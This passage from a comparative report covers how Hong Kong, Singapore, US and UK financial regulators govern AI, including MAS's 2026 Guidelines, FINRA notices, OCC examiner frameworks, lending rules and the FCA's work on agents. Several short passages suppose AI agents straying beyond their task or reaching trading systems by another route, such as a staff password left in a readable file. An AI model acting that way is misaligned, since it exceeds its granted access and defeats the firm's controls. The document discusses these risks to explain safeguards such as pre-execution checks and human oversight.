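On 28 October 2024, two weeks before the circular, Hong Kong's Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau, the government department in charge of financial policy, published a policy statement on the responsible application of AI in the financial market. The bureau described a "dual-track" approach of promoting AI in finance while dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, loss of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. It expects financial institutions to have a strategy for governing AI, to buy and use AI systems in a way that reflects their risks, and to maintain human oversight. The statement creates no duties and leaves the detail to the regulators.

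As part of the promotional track, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology would offer financial firms a language model it had developed, along with computing resources, advice and training. A firm that runs a model on its own premises does not have to send client data to an outside company, which responds to one of the SFC's worries.

Hong Kong's banks have had guidance on AI for longer than its brokers have. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the city's central bank and supervises its banks, issued two circulars in November 2019. One contains general principles on governance and on designing AI applications and monitoring them in use. For instance, banks should be able to explain their systems to a degree that fits the purpose, and keep records that an auditor can follow. The other covers consumer protection under four themes: governance and accountability,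 fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection.

In August 2024 the HKMA extended the consumer principles to generative AI. It asked banks to tell customers when generative AI is being used, to watch for unfair results, and to let customers opt out or ask for a person as far as practicable. It also favoured keeping a human in the loop while the technology is immature. The HKMA's reasons resemble the SFC's, but its guidance covers customers of every banking service, including loan applicants, whereas the SFC's high-risk category concerns investors.

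A financial group's structure can affect which text applies. The SFC's circular addresses licensed corporations, which would include a bank's separate brokerage company. A bank that sells securities itself is a "registered institution", and the HKMA is its front-line supervisor. Different regulators could therefore supervise similar chatbots in the same group.

The HKMA also pushes banks to use AI. In September 2024 it asked them to study whether AI could improve the way they monitor accounts for money laundering. With Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, it runs a sandbox in which banks try out generative AI with computing power and supervisory feedback. It announced a second group of participants in October 2025 and made AI one of the main themes of its Fintech 2030 strategy the following month. The HKMA may therefore tell a bank both to be careful with AI and to use it more.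 A bank with good controls can do both, but one that would prefer to wait has little room to do so.

### Singapore, from principles to guidelines

MAS started with principles and added detail over several years. In 2018 it worked with the industry to draw up principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Under these principles, a firm should be able to justify any AI-driven decision that systematically disadvantages a group of people, and should hold all AI-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards it applies to human ones. It is accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should have a way to ask about a decision and appeal against it.

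Principles this general are hard to apply. A lender can support fairness, for example, without knowing how to measure it. MAS therefore began working with a group of firms in November 2019 on Veritas, a project that produced assessment methods, a software toolkit and case studies. After ChatGPT appeared, a successor project, MindForge, published a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023.

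In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how a selection of banks managed AI models, and in December it published the good practices it had found in an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Banks were using AI widely by then, though mostly conventional AI. They used models built from decision trees to estimate how many borrowers would repay early and to detect suspicious transactions, and they used AI to forecast demand for services such as cash withdrawals at ATMs. Generative AI was at an early stage, and banks were using it to help their own staff rather than to serve customers directly.

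The review found that banks struggled to decide what counts as AI. MAS saw considerable ambiguity even with a widely accepted definition, such as the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most banks adapted the definition of a model in their existing model risk policies. Some looked for uncertainty in the output, a feature that AI shares with conventional statistical models. The staff who control model risk often had the final say. The decision matters because a system not classified as AI won't appear in the inventory and may escape every later check.

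According to MAS, a good inventory records where the bank uses each system and the conditions of its approval, including the purpose and jurisdiction. A model approved for customers in Singapore is not automatically approved for those in Malaysia. MAS considered these records important because unapproved use of AI, especially in riskier areas, can do serious damage. For a bank that works across borders, the inventory is also the most practical way to find out which regulators' expectations apply to each system.

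The consultation followed on 13 November 2025 and ran until 31 January 2026. The draft Guidelines turned much of what MAS had observed at a few banks into expectations for the whole sector, from insurers to payment companies. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the change as a move towards "supervisory-ready expectations", and the firm's lawyers think MAS is now more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. That seems right, because an inspector can check a bank's AI inventory more easily than its commitment to fairness.

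MAS published the toolkit from MindForge's second phase on 20 March 2026, while the Guidelines were still in draft. The toolkit includes a handbook with 17 "considerations", each broken down into practices, and case studies from participating firms. Its four parts match those of the draft Guidelines. It covers conventional AI, generative AI and agents (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). Four days later, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI (Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers both). The industry thus wrote much of the manual for the Guidelines before MAS had finalised them. This gives firms advice they can use, but large banks' habits may become the norm for small firms with different needs.

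### The Guidelines of 7 October 2026

The final Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They also apply on a group basis, according to Digital Policy Alert, which probably means that a Singapore bank has to consider the AI in its subsidiaries. The table shows the four sections that contain the expectations. The third column follows Hogan Lovells' summary of the consultation draft, and the dates are from the final text.

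| Section | Subject | What MAS set out in the draft | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight | The board and senior management ensure that the firm's risk framework is adequate for its use of AI and foster a suitable risk culture | From 7 October 2027 |
| 4 | Risk management systems | The firm identifies its uses of AI, keeps an inventory, rates the materiality of each use and assigns responsibility for this work | From 7 October 2027 |
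| 5 | Life cycle controls | The firm controls data, explainability, human oversight, third-party AI, testing, security and records, from the first idea until it retires the system | By 7 October 2028 |
| 6 | Capability and capacity | The firm has competent staff and adequate technology | By 7 October 2028 |

The materiality rating determines how much of Section 5 a firm must apply to each system. In the draft, MAS named three factors for the rating. Impact is the harm a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and how the firm applies them. Reliance is how much autonomy the firm gives the system and how much people oversee it.

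Suppose a bank uses three AI systems. A language model summarises internal meetings. It is complex, but its mistakes do little harm and attendees can correct them, so the bank would rate it low. A decision-tree model approves small loans. It is simpler, and the bank can measure how much each factor contributes to its predictions, but it affects people's lives and nobody checks individual decisions, so it deserves a high rating. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts falls in between. Its rating would rise if the bank let it move money, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

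That last case shows why reliance is a useful factor. The American guidance bases a model's materiality on exposure and purpose, neither of which directly measures how closely people supervise it. But complexity and reliance are hard to quantify, and MAS left the list of factors open, so two careful banks could rate the same chatbot differently. Banks also have an incentive to assign low ratings, which mean less testing and paperwork. The reliability of a rating therefore depends on the independence of the people who assign it, and MAS's inspectors will probably want to see how a bank arrived at its low ratings as well as its high ones.

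The draft gives small firms some relief by requiring the full framework only where AI is an integrated part of an institution's business processes. Other institutions need only basic policies. An insurance broker whose staff sometimes use a chatbot to improve their emails would need rules on what they may type into it, but not a validation team.

Institutions also remain accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide as part of the services they deliver (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)). MAS, like the SFC, supervises the firm, not the software company. In the draft, MAS asked institutions to consider how open a provider is about how it has handled key risks. If a provider discloses nothing, an institution can limit what it uses the product for, add its own checks or look for another supplier.

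### What changed after the consultation

The clearest change was to the timetable. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition period (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). The final text keeps the 12 months for Sections 3 and 4 but gives institutions a second year for Sections 5 and 6 (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). The order makes sense because a bank has to know which systems it has and how much they matter before it can decide which controls each one needs. But for a year, a bank may know that a system is high-risk without MAS yet expecting the controls that go with that rating. Existing expectations on technology risk, cybersecurity and outsourcing continue to apply during the transition.

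MAS kept the draft's basic design and broad scope, and the phasing still follows the order of the draft's four areas. MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. Industry bodies such as the securities association ASIFMA (2026) had supported the aims while commenting on the detail. In its public summary in October, MAS gave third-party AI more prominence, listing it as one of four key expectations alongside oversight, life cycle management and proportionality. The draft had covered it among the life cycle controls.

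The new date for Sections 3 and 4 is eight weeks before 2 December 2027, when the EU's postponed duties for credit scoring and insurance begin. A bank that operates in both places can do much of the preparation once. The timing is probably a coincidence, since MAS proposed 12 months well before the EU settled its new date.

### Checking what agents are about to do

AI agents pose a problem that the model risk cycle wasn't designed for. An agent that can open files, fill in forms and send instructions may combine those steps in ways that testing didn't cover, and one bad action can do harm before it appears in a monitoring report.

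On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of industry partners proposed a framework of safeguards for AI agents in a white paper. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, links the framework to BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme that supports responsible AI in finance. The central idea is to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. According to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026), the checks could affect wealth management and client engagement, where firms often use agents to review documents, produce structured assessments and prepare personalised insights for customers.

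Suppose a wealth manager asks an agent to rebalance a client's portfolio. The agent works out the trades but cannot send them to the market itself. A separate control checks them against the client's instructions, the firm's trading limits and the products the client may hold, then releases the orders, blocks them or passes them to an employee. The EU's rules for trading algorithms already apply this idea to erroneous orders. The SFC's human review of investment advice also happens before the output reaches anyone, but a check on an agent can be automatic, so it need not slow the agent down much.

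A pre-execution check catches only what someone thought to look for. It would pass a recommendation for a poor but permitted fund, and it might pass a long series of small payments that together empty an account. The firm also has to make sure that the agent cannot reach the market another way, such as by using a staff password left in a file it can read. These checks limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not show that its judgement is sound.

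The white paper has less weight than the Guidelines, and firms are free to ignore it, but the Guidelines also cover agents. From October 2027, MAS will expect banks to list their agents in their inventories and rate each one. The reliance factor should raise many of those ratings. MAS plans to consult the sector again in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, so firms may deploy many agents before MAS sets detailed expectations.

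MAS has reasons to move quickly. In July it also formed a taskforce with the banks' association on the cyber and technology risks of frontier AI models. On 18 November Singapore's deputy prime minister, who also chairs MAS, announced three "National AI Missions" for financial services, on financial crime, small-business lending and safe transactions by AI agents (Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). Singapore clearly intends agents to handle money, and MAS has to work out the controls while promoting the use of agents.

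### References to the EU AI Act

Neither regulator presents its text as a response to the EU AI Act. The SFC starts from Hong Kong's own conduct rules and doesn't cite the Act as a model. Like the Act, it uses the term "high-risk", but it applies the term to investment advice and research, which are not on the Act's high-risk list.

The foreign sources that MAS named suggest influences other than the EU's AI Act. Its 2024 information paper used the OECD's definition of AI to illustrate how hard the term is to define. The paper also compared banks' principles for responsible AI with similar ones that the HKMA and De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, issued in 2019. The Dutch bank is an EU authority, but it issued its principles two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In October 2026 MAS referred to "financial regulators and international bodies" that were highlighting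 the need to manage AI risks, but the passage that Tan quotes names no particular country or law. MAS also reported support from the consultation for a principles-based approach, a description that most people wouldn't apply to the AI Act.

*MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the draft as "generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act" but warns that its detailed controls would probably still mean major compliance work. A bank's compliance department may care more about that workload than about how the draft compares with the EU's law.

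Officials can read a foreign law closely without citing it, so silence about the AI Act is weak evidence that it had no influence. The dates are more informative. Singapore had its principles on fairness and accountability in 2018 and Hong Kong's banks had theirs in 2019, so the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, can't have been the source of either. It could still have influenced the more detailed texts of 2024 to 2026.

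## How do FINRA and other US regulators treat AI?

US financial regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI and publish documents explaining how they expect those rules to work. They have no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on software that steers investors' behaviour, but withdrew it two years later. A firm's obligations also depend on who supervises it, because federal agencies, FINRA (a private body) and the states share oversight.

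### FINRA's old rules and the new tool

FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight, stated its position on AI in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (June 2024). The notice adds no new requirements or interpretations. FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so they apply to a language model as they do to any other tool, whether the firm built it or bought it. They also apply to AI features embedded in products a firm already has. If an email supplier adds an AI summariser in a routine update, the broker has to supervise it, even if it didn't choose the feature.

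Rule 3110, one of the two rules that matter most, requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA gives the example of a firm that uses generative AI to review its staff's electronic correspondence. Its procedures should cover model risk, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. This makes sense because software that fails to recognise one kind of dubious promise will miss it in every mailbox, not just once as a human reviewer might.

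FINRA Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced and not to mislead. A broker whose chatbot tells a customer that a bond fund cannot lose money breaches the rule, just as it would by making that claim in a brochure. The rule generally requires a senior employee to approve material for a wide retail audience before the firm uses it, while messages to a few customers need only risk-based review. Under FINRA's published answers to questions about advertising, the category a chatbot falls into depends on the nature of its messages and how many people receive them. A chatbot that at first needs only risk-based review could therefore need advance approval of its answers as more customers use it.

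FINRA invited firms to ask for interpretations and to suggest how it might modernise its rules. Until it modernises them, brokers know which duties apply but not how much checking satisfies them. Hong Kong's SFC was more specific, asking for human review of investment advice before it reaches the client. FINRA's approach leaves more room for automated advice but makes it less clear whether a given system meets the rules.

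### From chatbots to agents

FINRA has added detail mainly through its annual oversight reports, which describe what its staff have seen and which practices seem to work. The 2026 edition, published in December 2025, had a separate section on generative AI and discussed AI agents for the first time (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). FINRA expected firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they actually use (DLA Piper, *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations*, 2025). It wanted people to keep monitoring model outputs, and suggested that firms might need to track agents' actions and restrict their access to systems (Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). Debevoise advised firms to offer staff an approved AI tool, which makes them less likely to use an unapproved, unsupervised one.

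InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described early uses of AI agents and asked firms how they were handling them. FINRA published its next report on 7 December. By then, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), a quarter of its members had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, since firms can report only the use they know about.

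FINRA is concerned that AI agents can stray beyond their intended task and that one hallucinated fact can cause further errors in later steps. Limited records make it harder to reconstruct what happened. FINRA suggested safeguards including narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggested keeping agents away from systems that trade, make payments or change customer accounts.

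That last suggestion is more restrictive than the MAS white paper of July, which would let an agent act once a separate control had checked the action. A broker following FINRA's suggestion could still let an agent draft trades for an employee to enter, but would lose much of the agent's speed. These are only suggested practices, so a firm that connects an agent to its trading system with good controls does not break any rule by doing so.

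Almazora notes that FINRA has also considered a fraud "speed bump" that would double a hold to ten business days. This would help against scams that use cloned voices, but it is a general anti-fraud measure, not an AI rule.

### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" to address a problem that can arise in trading apps. If a broker earns money each time a customer trades, its software can learn which notifications make people trade more and send them to customers who would do better to leave their savings alone, even if nobody intends harm.

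Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that the SEC's withdrawn proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of technology such as AI. Firms would have had to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any conflict that put their interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, and firms would also have needed written procedures and records. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal aimed to stop firms using technology to influence investors "to the investor’s detriment and the benefit of the firm".

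The legal blog freewritings.law (2025) called the SEC's proposal "extremely controversial". Much of the controversy came from its definition of the technology, which covered almost any analytical or computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour. Critics argued that this could include a spreadsheet or an ordinary retirement calculator. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry body, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" around the use of technology, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

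Opponents also had a fair point that the proposal duplicated existing duties. Brokers already had to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommended something, and advisers already owed their clients a fiduciary duty. But a notification that a share is "trending" may not count as a recommendation, in which case the broker's duty would not apply. The proposal would have covered such notifications. A narrower rule, limited to software that learns from customers' behaviour, might have covered them too while meeting most of the objections.

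The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 others. In the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said that any future action in these areas would need a new proposal. That would require another round of public comment.

Since then the SEC has relied on examinations and its existing powers. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the agency's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October 2026, cover AI threats alongside fee conflicts and complex products. That month the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The SEC can also punish false claims about AI without any new rule. In March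 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

### Banks after SR 11-7

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and supervisors in many other countries knew it. Banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so its replacement in April 2026 mattered even though neither text was binding.

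The new guidance keeps the cycle of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models, but fewer banks need to pay attention to it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusual exposure to model risk. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. In April the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, a common use of AI at banks.

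The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, but wrote in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. A bank therefore cannot use the exclusion to justify releasing an untested chatbot. The footnote does not help banks decide what to test, however, and the public request for information that was supposed to come next was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

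Federal guidance on AI had stopped short of rules, but by June regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Their questions covered lending, among other areas, and lawyers expected mortgage brokers to face similar ones (Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

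### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners their own framework, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title follows an executive order issued that autumn and is misleading to anyone outside the US government, because the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, including a bank's customer-service chatbot.

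The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight, privacy, testing and suppliers. The OCC's main idea is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. A simple program that can start transactions may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

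American supervisors use a factor similar to "reliance" in Singapore's Guidelines. The OCC classifies risk by potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. MAS's draft also counted complexity, so a complex but harmless system could receive a slightly higher risk rating in Singapore than under the OCC.

The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "human-in-the-loop" means a person approves an output or action before the bank uses it, while "human-on-the-loop" means a person watches the system and is able to intervene. A bank might use the first for an agent that refuses mortgages and the second for one that blocks suspicious card payments, where waiting for approval would take too long. However, an employee who watches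 ten thousand decisions an hour can do little to intervene, so a bank could describe a system as "human-on-the-loop" when it has little real oversight.

The two countries' frameworks differ much more in legal force. MAS tells institutions what it expects of them. The OCC wrote its framework for examiners, and Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Its wording is unusually cautious. A bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure, and classification "may" depend on certain factors. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it. Still, banks will prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask, and many informal texts gain influence this way.

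Examiners' influence over how banks use AI depends on what they can do when a bank's answers are unsatisfactory. In 2026, the federal bank regulators raised the threshold for supervisory findings, saying examiners had become too concerned with processes and minor issues. Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, called this the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since the 2008 crisis. An incomplete AI inventory may now pass without a formal finding, because it is a process fault until something goes wrong. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to drop the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

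The OCC supervises only nationally chartered banks, federal savings associations and branches of foreign banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. These materials may therefore reach more banks than either federal text.

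### Reasons for refusing credit

The strongest American rules on AI in lending are two statutes more than fifty years old. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 also forbids discrimination in home loans. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, failing to reach the qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

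This duty requires lenders to work out how a model reached its score. If a lender requires a score of 640 and an applicant gets 610, the lender compares her with a typical applicant at the cut-off and calculates how much each factor changed the result. High card balances lowered her score by 22 points, a short credit history by 14 and a recent late payment by nine, while a steady income added 15. The lender would report the balances and the short history first. This is arithmetic in a simple scorecard, but the factors in a machine-learned model interact, so two respectable methods of dividing up the score can rank the reasons differently.

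The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot avoid explaining a credit denial by saying its model is too complex. In 2023 it added that lenders should not simply tick the nearest reason on a standard form. The duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it would apply even without the circulars. It also still applies after the OCC's withdrawal in April of its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

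From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will let people who are refused credit ask for an explanation if the AI system used is high-risk. The American rule already applies, covers conventional scorecards as well as AI, and extends in modified form to business loans. It is narrower, though, in that lenders must explain why they refused credit but not what part the software played.

Discrimination is harder to detect than a missing explanation, because a model can disadvantage a group without using race, for instance by relying on postcodes. American law has traditionally dealt with this through "disparate impact", the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either lacks a good enough justification or could have used a less harmful alternative. Lenders test for disparate impact, but outside mortgages they generally may not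 ask applicants their race. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses instead, which is crude but better than not testing.

The federal government has been moving away from disparate impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. A lender that only had to avoid intentional discrimination would have much less reason to test its model for unequal results. The EU's AI Act requires providers to look for bias in their data, so US and EU rules have been diverging on this point. State laws and the Fair Housing Act still give lenders some reason to keep testing.

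### The states and the attempt to override them

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed the American law most like the EU's AI Act. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions, including loan and insurance decisions, and required the companies that build and use such systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Companies using a system also had to assess its impact and tell consumers about the system. The governor signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to refine it. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Its content remained in dispute, so a lender needs to check the current statute instead of relying on descriptions of the 2024 version.

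That version treated a bank as compliant if its supervisor examined it under published rules or guidance at least as strict. Banks would have had trouble using the April 2026 federal guidance to claim compliance, because the agencies wrote that it contains no enforceable standards. So lighter federal guidance could have left banks more exposed to state law.

Insurance is regulated mainly by the states. Their regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. It also says insurers should keep a written programme for governing and testing their AI systems, including those they buy, and be ready to show it to an examiner. Unlike the high-risk list in the AI Act,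 the bulletin covers motor and home insurance and claims handling.

In a July 2024 letter, New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, asked insurers that use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing to test whether the results unfairly discriminate, and to document the tests. In an October letter, it explained how firms should address AI risks under its existing cybersecurity regulation, such as criminals imitating an executive's voice to obtain a payment. Neither letter created a new regulation, but the department licenses many of the country's largest insurers and can examine them on both subjects.

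Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them at the federal level. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so whether these laws remain in force depends on Congress and the courts.

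A federal override of state AI laws would affect banks and insurers differently. Federal law already displaces state consumer finance laws that significantly interfere with a national bank's powers, so national banks can argue, without any new AI legislation, that some state AI rules don't apply to them. For insurers, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 provides that a federal statute does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal ban on state AI laws could therefore leave state insurance commissioners' rules in place.

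## What have the UK, Canada, Korea, Japan, China and others done?

British financial regulators, like FINRA in the United States, apply existing rules to AI and have decided against writing new ones. Canada's banking supervisor has rewritten its guideline on model risk to cover AI. South Korea has a general AI law that lists loan screening as a sensitive use. China regulates particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, through binding rules that apply to banks as well as internet companies. Japan's financial regulator has relied on a discussion paper.

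### Britain's conduct rules and senior managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In June 2026 it reaffirmed that it would not introduce AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. It relies mainly on the existing Consumer Duty and senior managers regime.

Since July 2023 the UK's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must not only avoid misleading customers but also find out how they fare. If an insurer's chatbot answered every question accurately, but customers who struggle with written English gave up on their claims twice as often as others, the insurer would have to notice the pattern and deal with it. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent similar harms by regulating the data and design of a few high-risk systems. The Consumer Duty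 covers far more uses of AI but tells firms much less about how to build them.

Under the senior managers regime, regulators approve the people who hold a firm's most important jobs, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, provided it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

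It is hard to say what counts as reasonable when a manager cannot fully understand an AI system. A head of lending who had experts test a bought-in model, limited its use and read regular reports on its errors would probably be safe, while one who relied on the vendor's brochure would not. Most managers will fall somewhere in between.

### Pressure from Parliament and industry

In January 2026 the UK Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The MPs wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers have to do to satisfy the regulator. The industry group TheCityUK made a similar request in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, asking for "targeted clarity"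 on both sets of rules, especially where a firm relies on unregulated technology suppliers. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

The regulators defended their record. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the MPs' description. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury said existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI, and the FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its framework applied to AI.

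On 19 October the FCA nevertheless published much of what the MPs had asked for. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its talks with firms and its testing programmes, including the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for experiments with AI. The examples concern the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something fails), according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

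No rule changed. Ropes & Gray describes such guidance as non-binding but expects boards and compliance teams to treat it as an important reference point. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned the FCA had found failings at more than 200 firms and might turn to enforcement. Lawyers have some incentive to predict investigations, but the FCA could bring cases under its existing rules without further notice.

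David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the October findings did little to explain what the FCA expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). He has a point, since a firm whose system resembles none of the published examples still has to guess. But more detailed guidance would bring the FCA closer to the AI rulebook it has said it does not want.

### AI agents and the limits of the FCA's authority

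Sheldon Mills led a separate review for the FCA on how AI might change retail finance into the 2030s. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) summarises his report, which the FCA published on 6 July with seven recommendations. Mills favoured keeping both main regimes. No firm that took part had argued for changing senior managers' accountability, though many wanted to know how to comply as systems became more autonomous. Mills also saw personal accountability as a protection in a race to adopt AI, because firms can treat fines as a cost of doing business more easily than managers can.

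Mills described a spectrum of autonomy, from a person doing the work with some help from AI to a person only setting limits and checking the results. AI agents move firms towards the second arrangement. Mills doubted that firms would reach full autonomy, writing that it "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

Agents also raise the question of which businesses the FCA can regulate. A person who asks a general chatbot whether to move her pension may get something close to financial advice from a company the FCA hasn't authorised. If the answer is bad, she may have no ombudsman or compensation scheme to turn to. In a survey for the review, 16% of people said they used AI to help with their finances, mostly to summarise, explain or compare information. The survey also found that 67% worried about lacking protection if something went wrong. Mills recommended that the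 FCA review the boundary of regulated activity within three to six months.

Payments are a harder case. If a customer tells an agent to move her savings whenever a better rate appears, her bank needs to know that the agent really acts for her, what limits she set, and who bears the loss if the money goes to a fraudster. A bank that doesn't know who bears the loss will probably ask her to confirm every transfer, which removes most of the benefit of using an agent. Mills therefore proposed a framework in which customers give agents limited, revocable authority. He wanted the FCA to build this on existing regulation instead of creating a new regime.

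The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, addressing technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), a regulated firm that uses agents keeps all its obligations, and so do its senior managers. The FCA also warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

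The FCA addresses a wider audience on AI than Hong Kong's SFC and Singapore's MAS, whose AI texts are only for firms they supervise. But it has limited power over the technology companies in that audience. They must comply with British financial law if they carry on a regulated activity or promote investments, but the FCA's expectations alone do not bind them.

### The Bank of England's model risk principles

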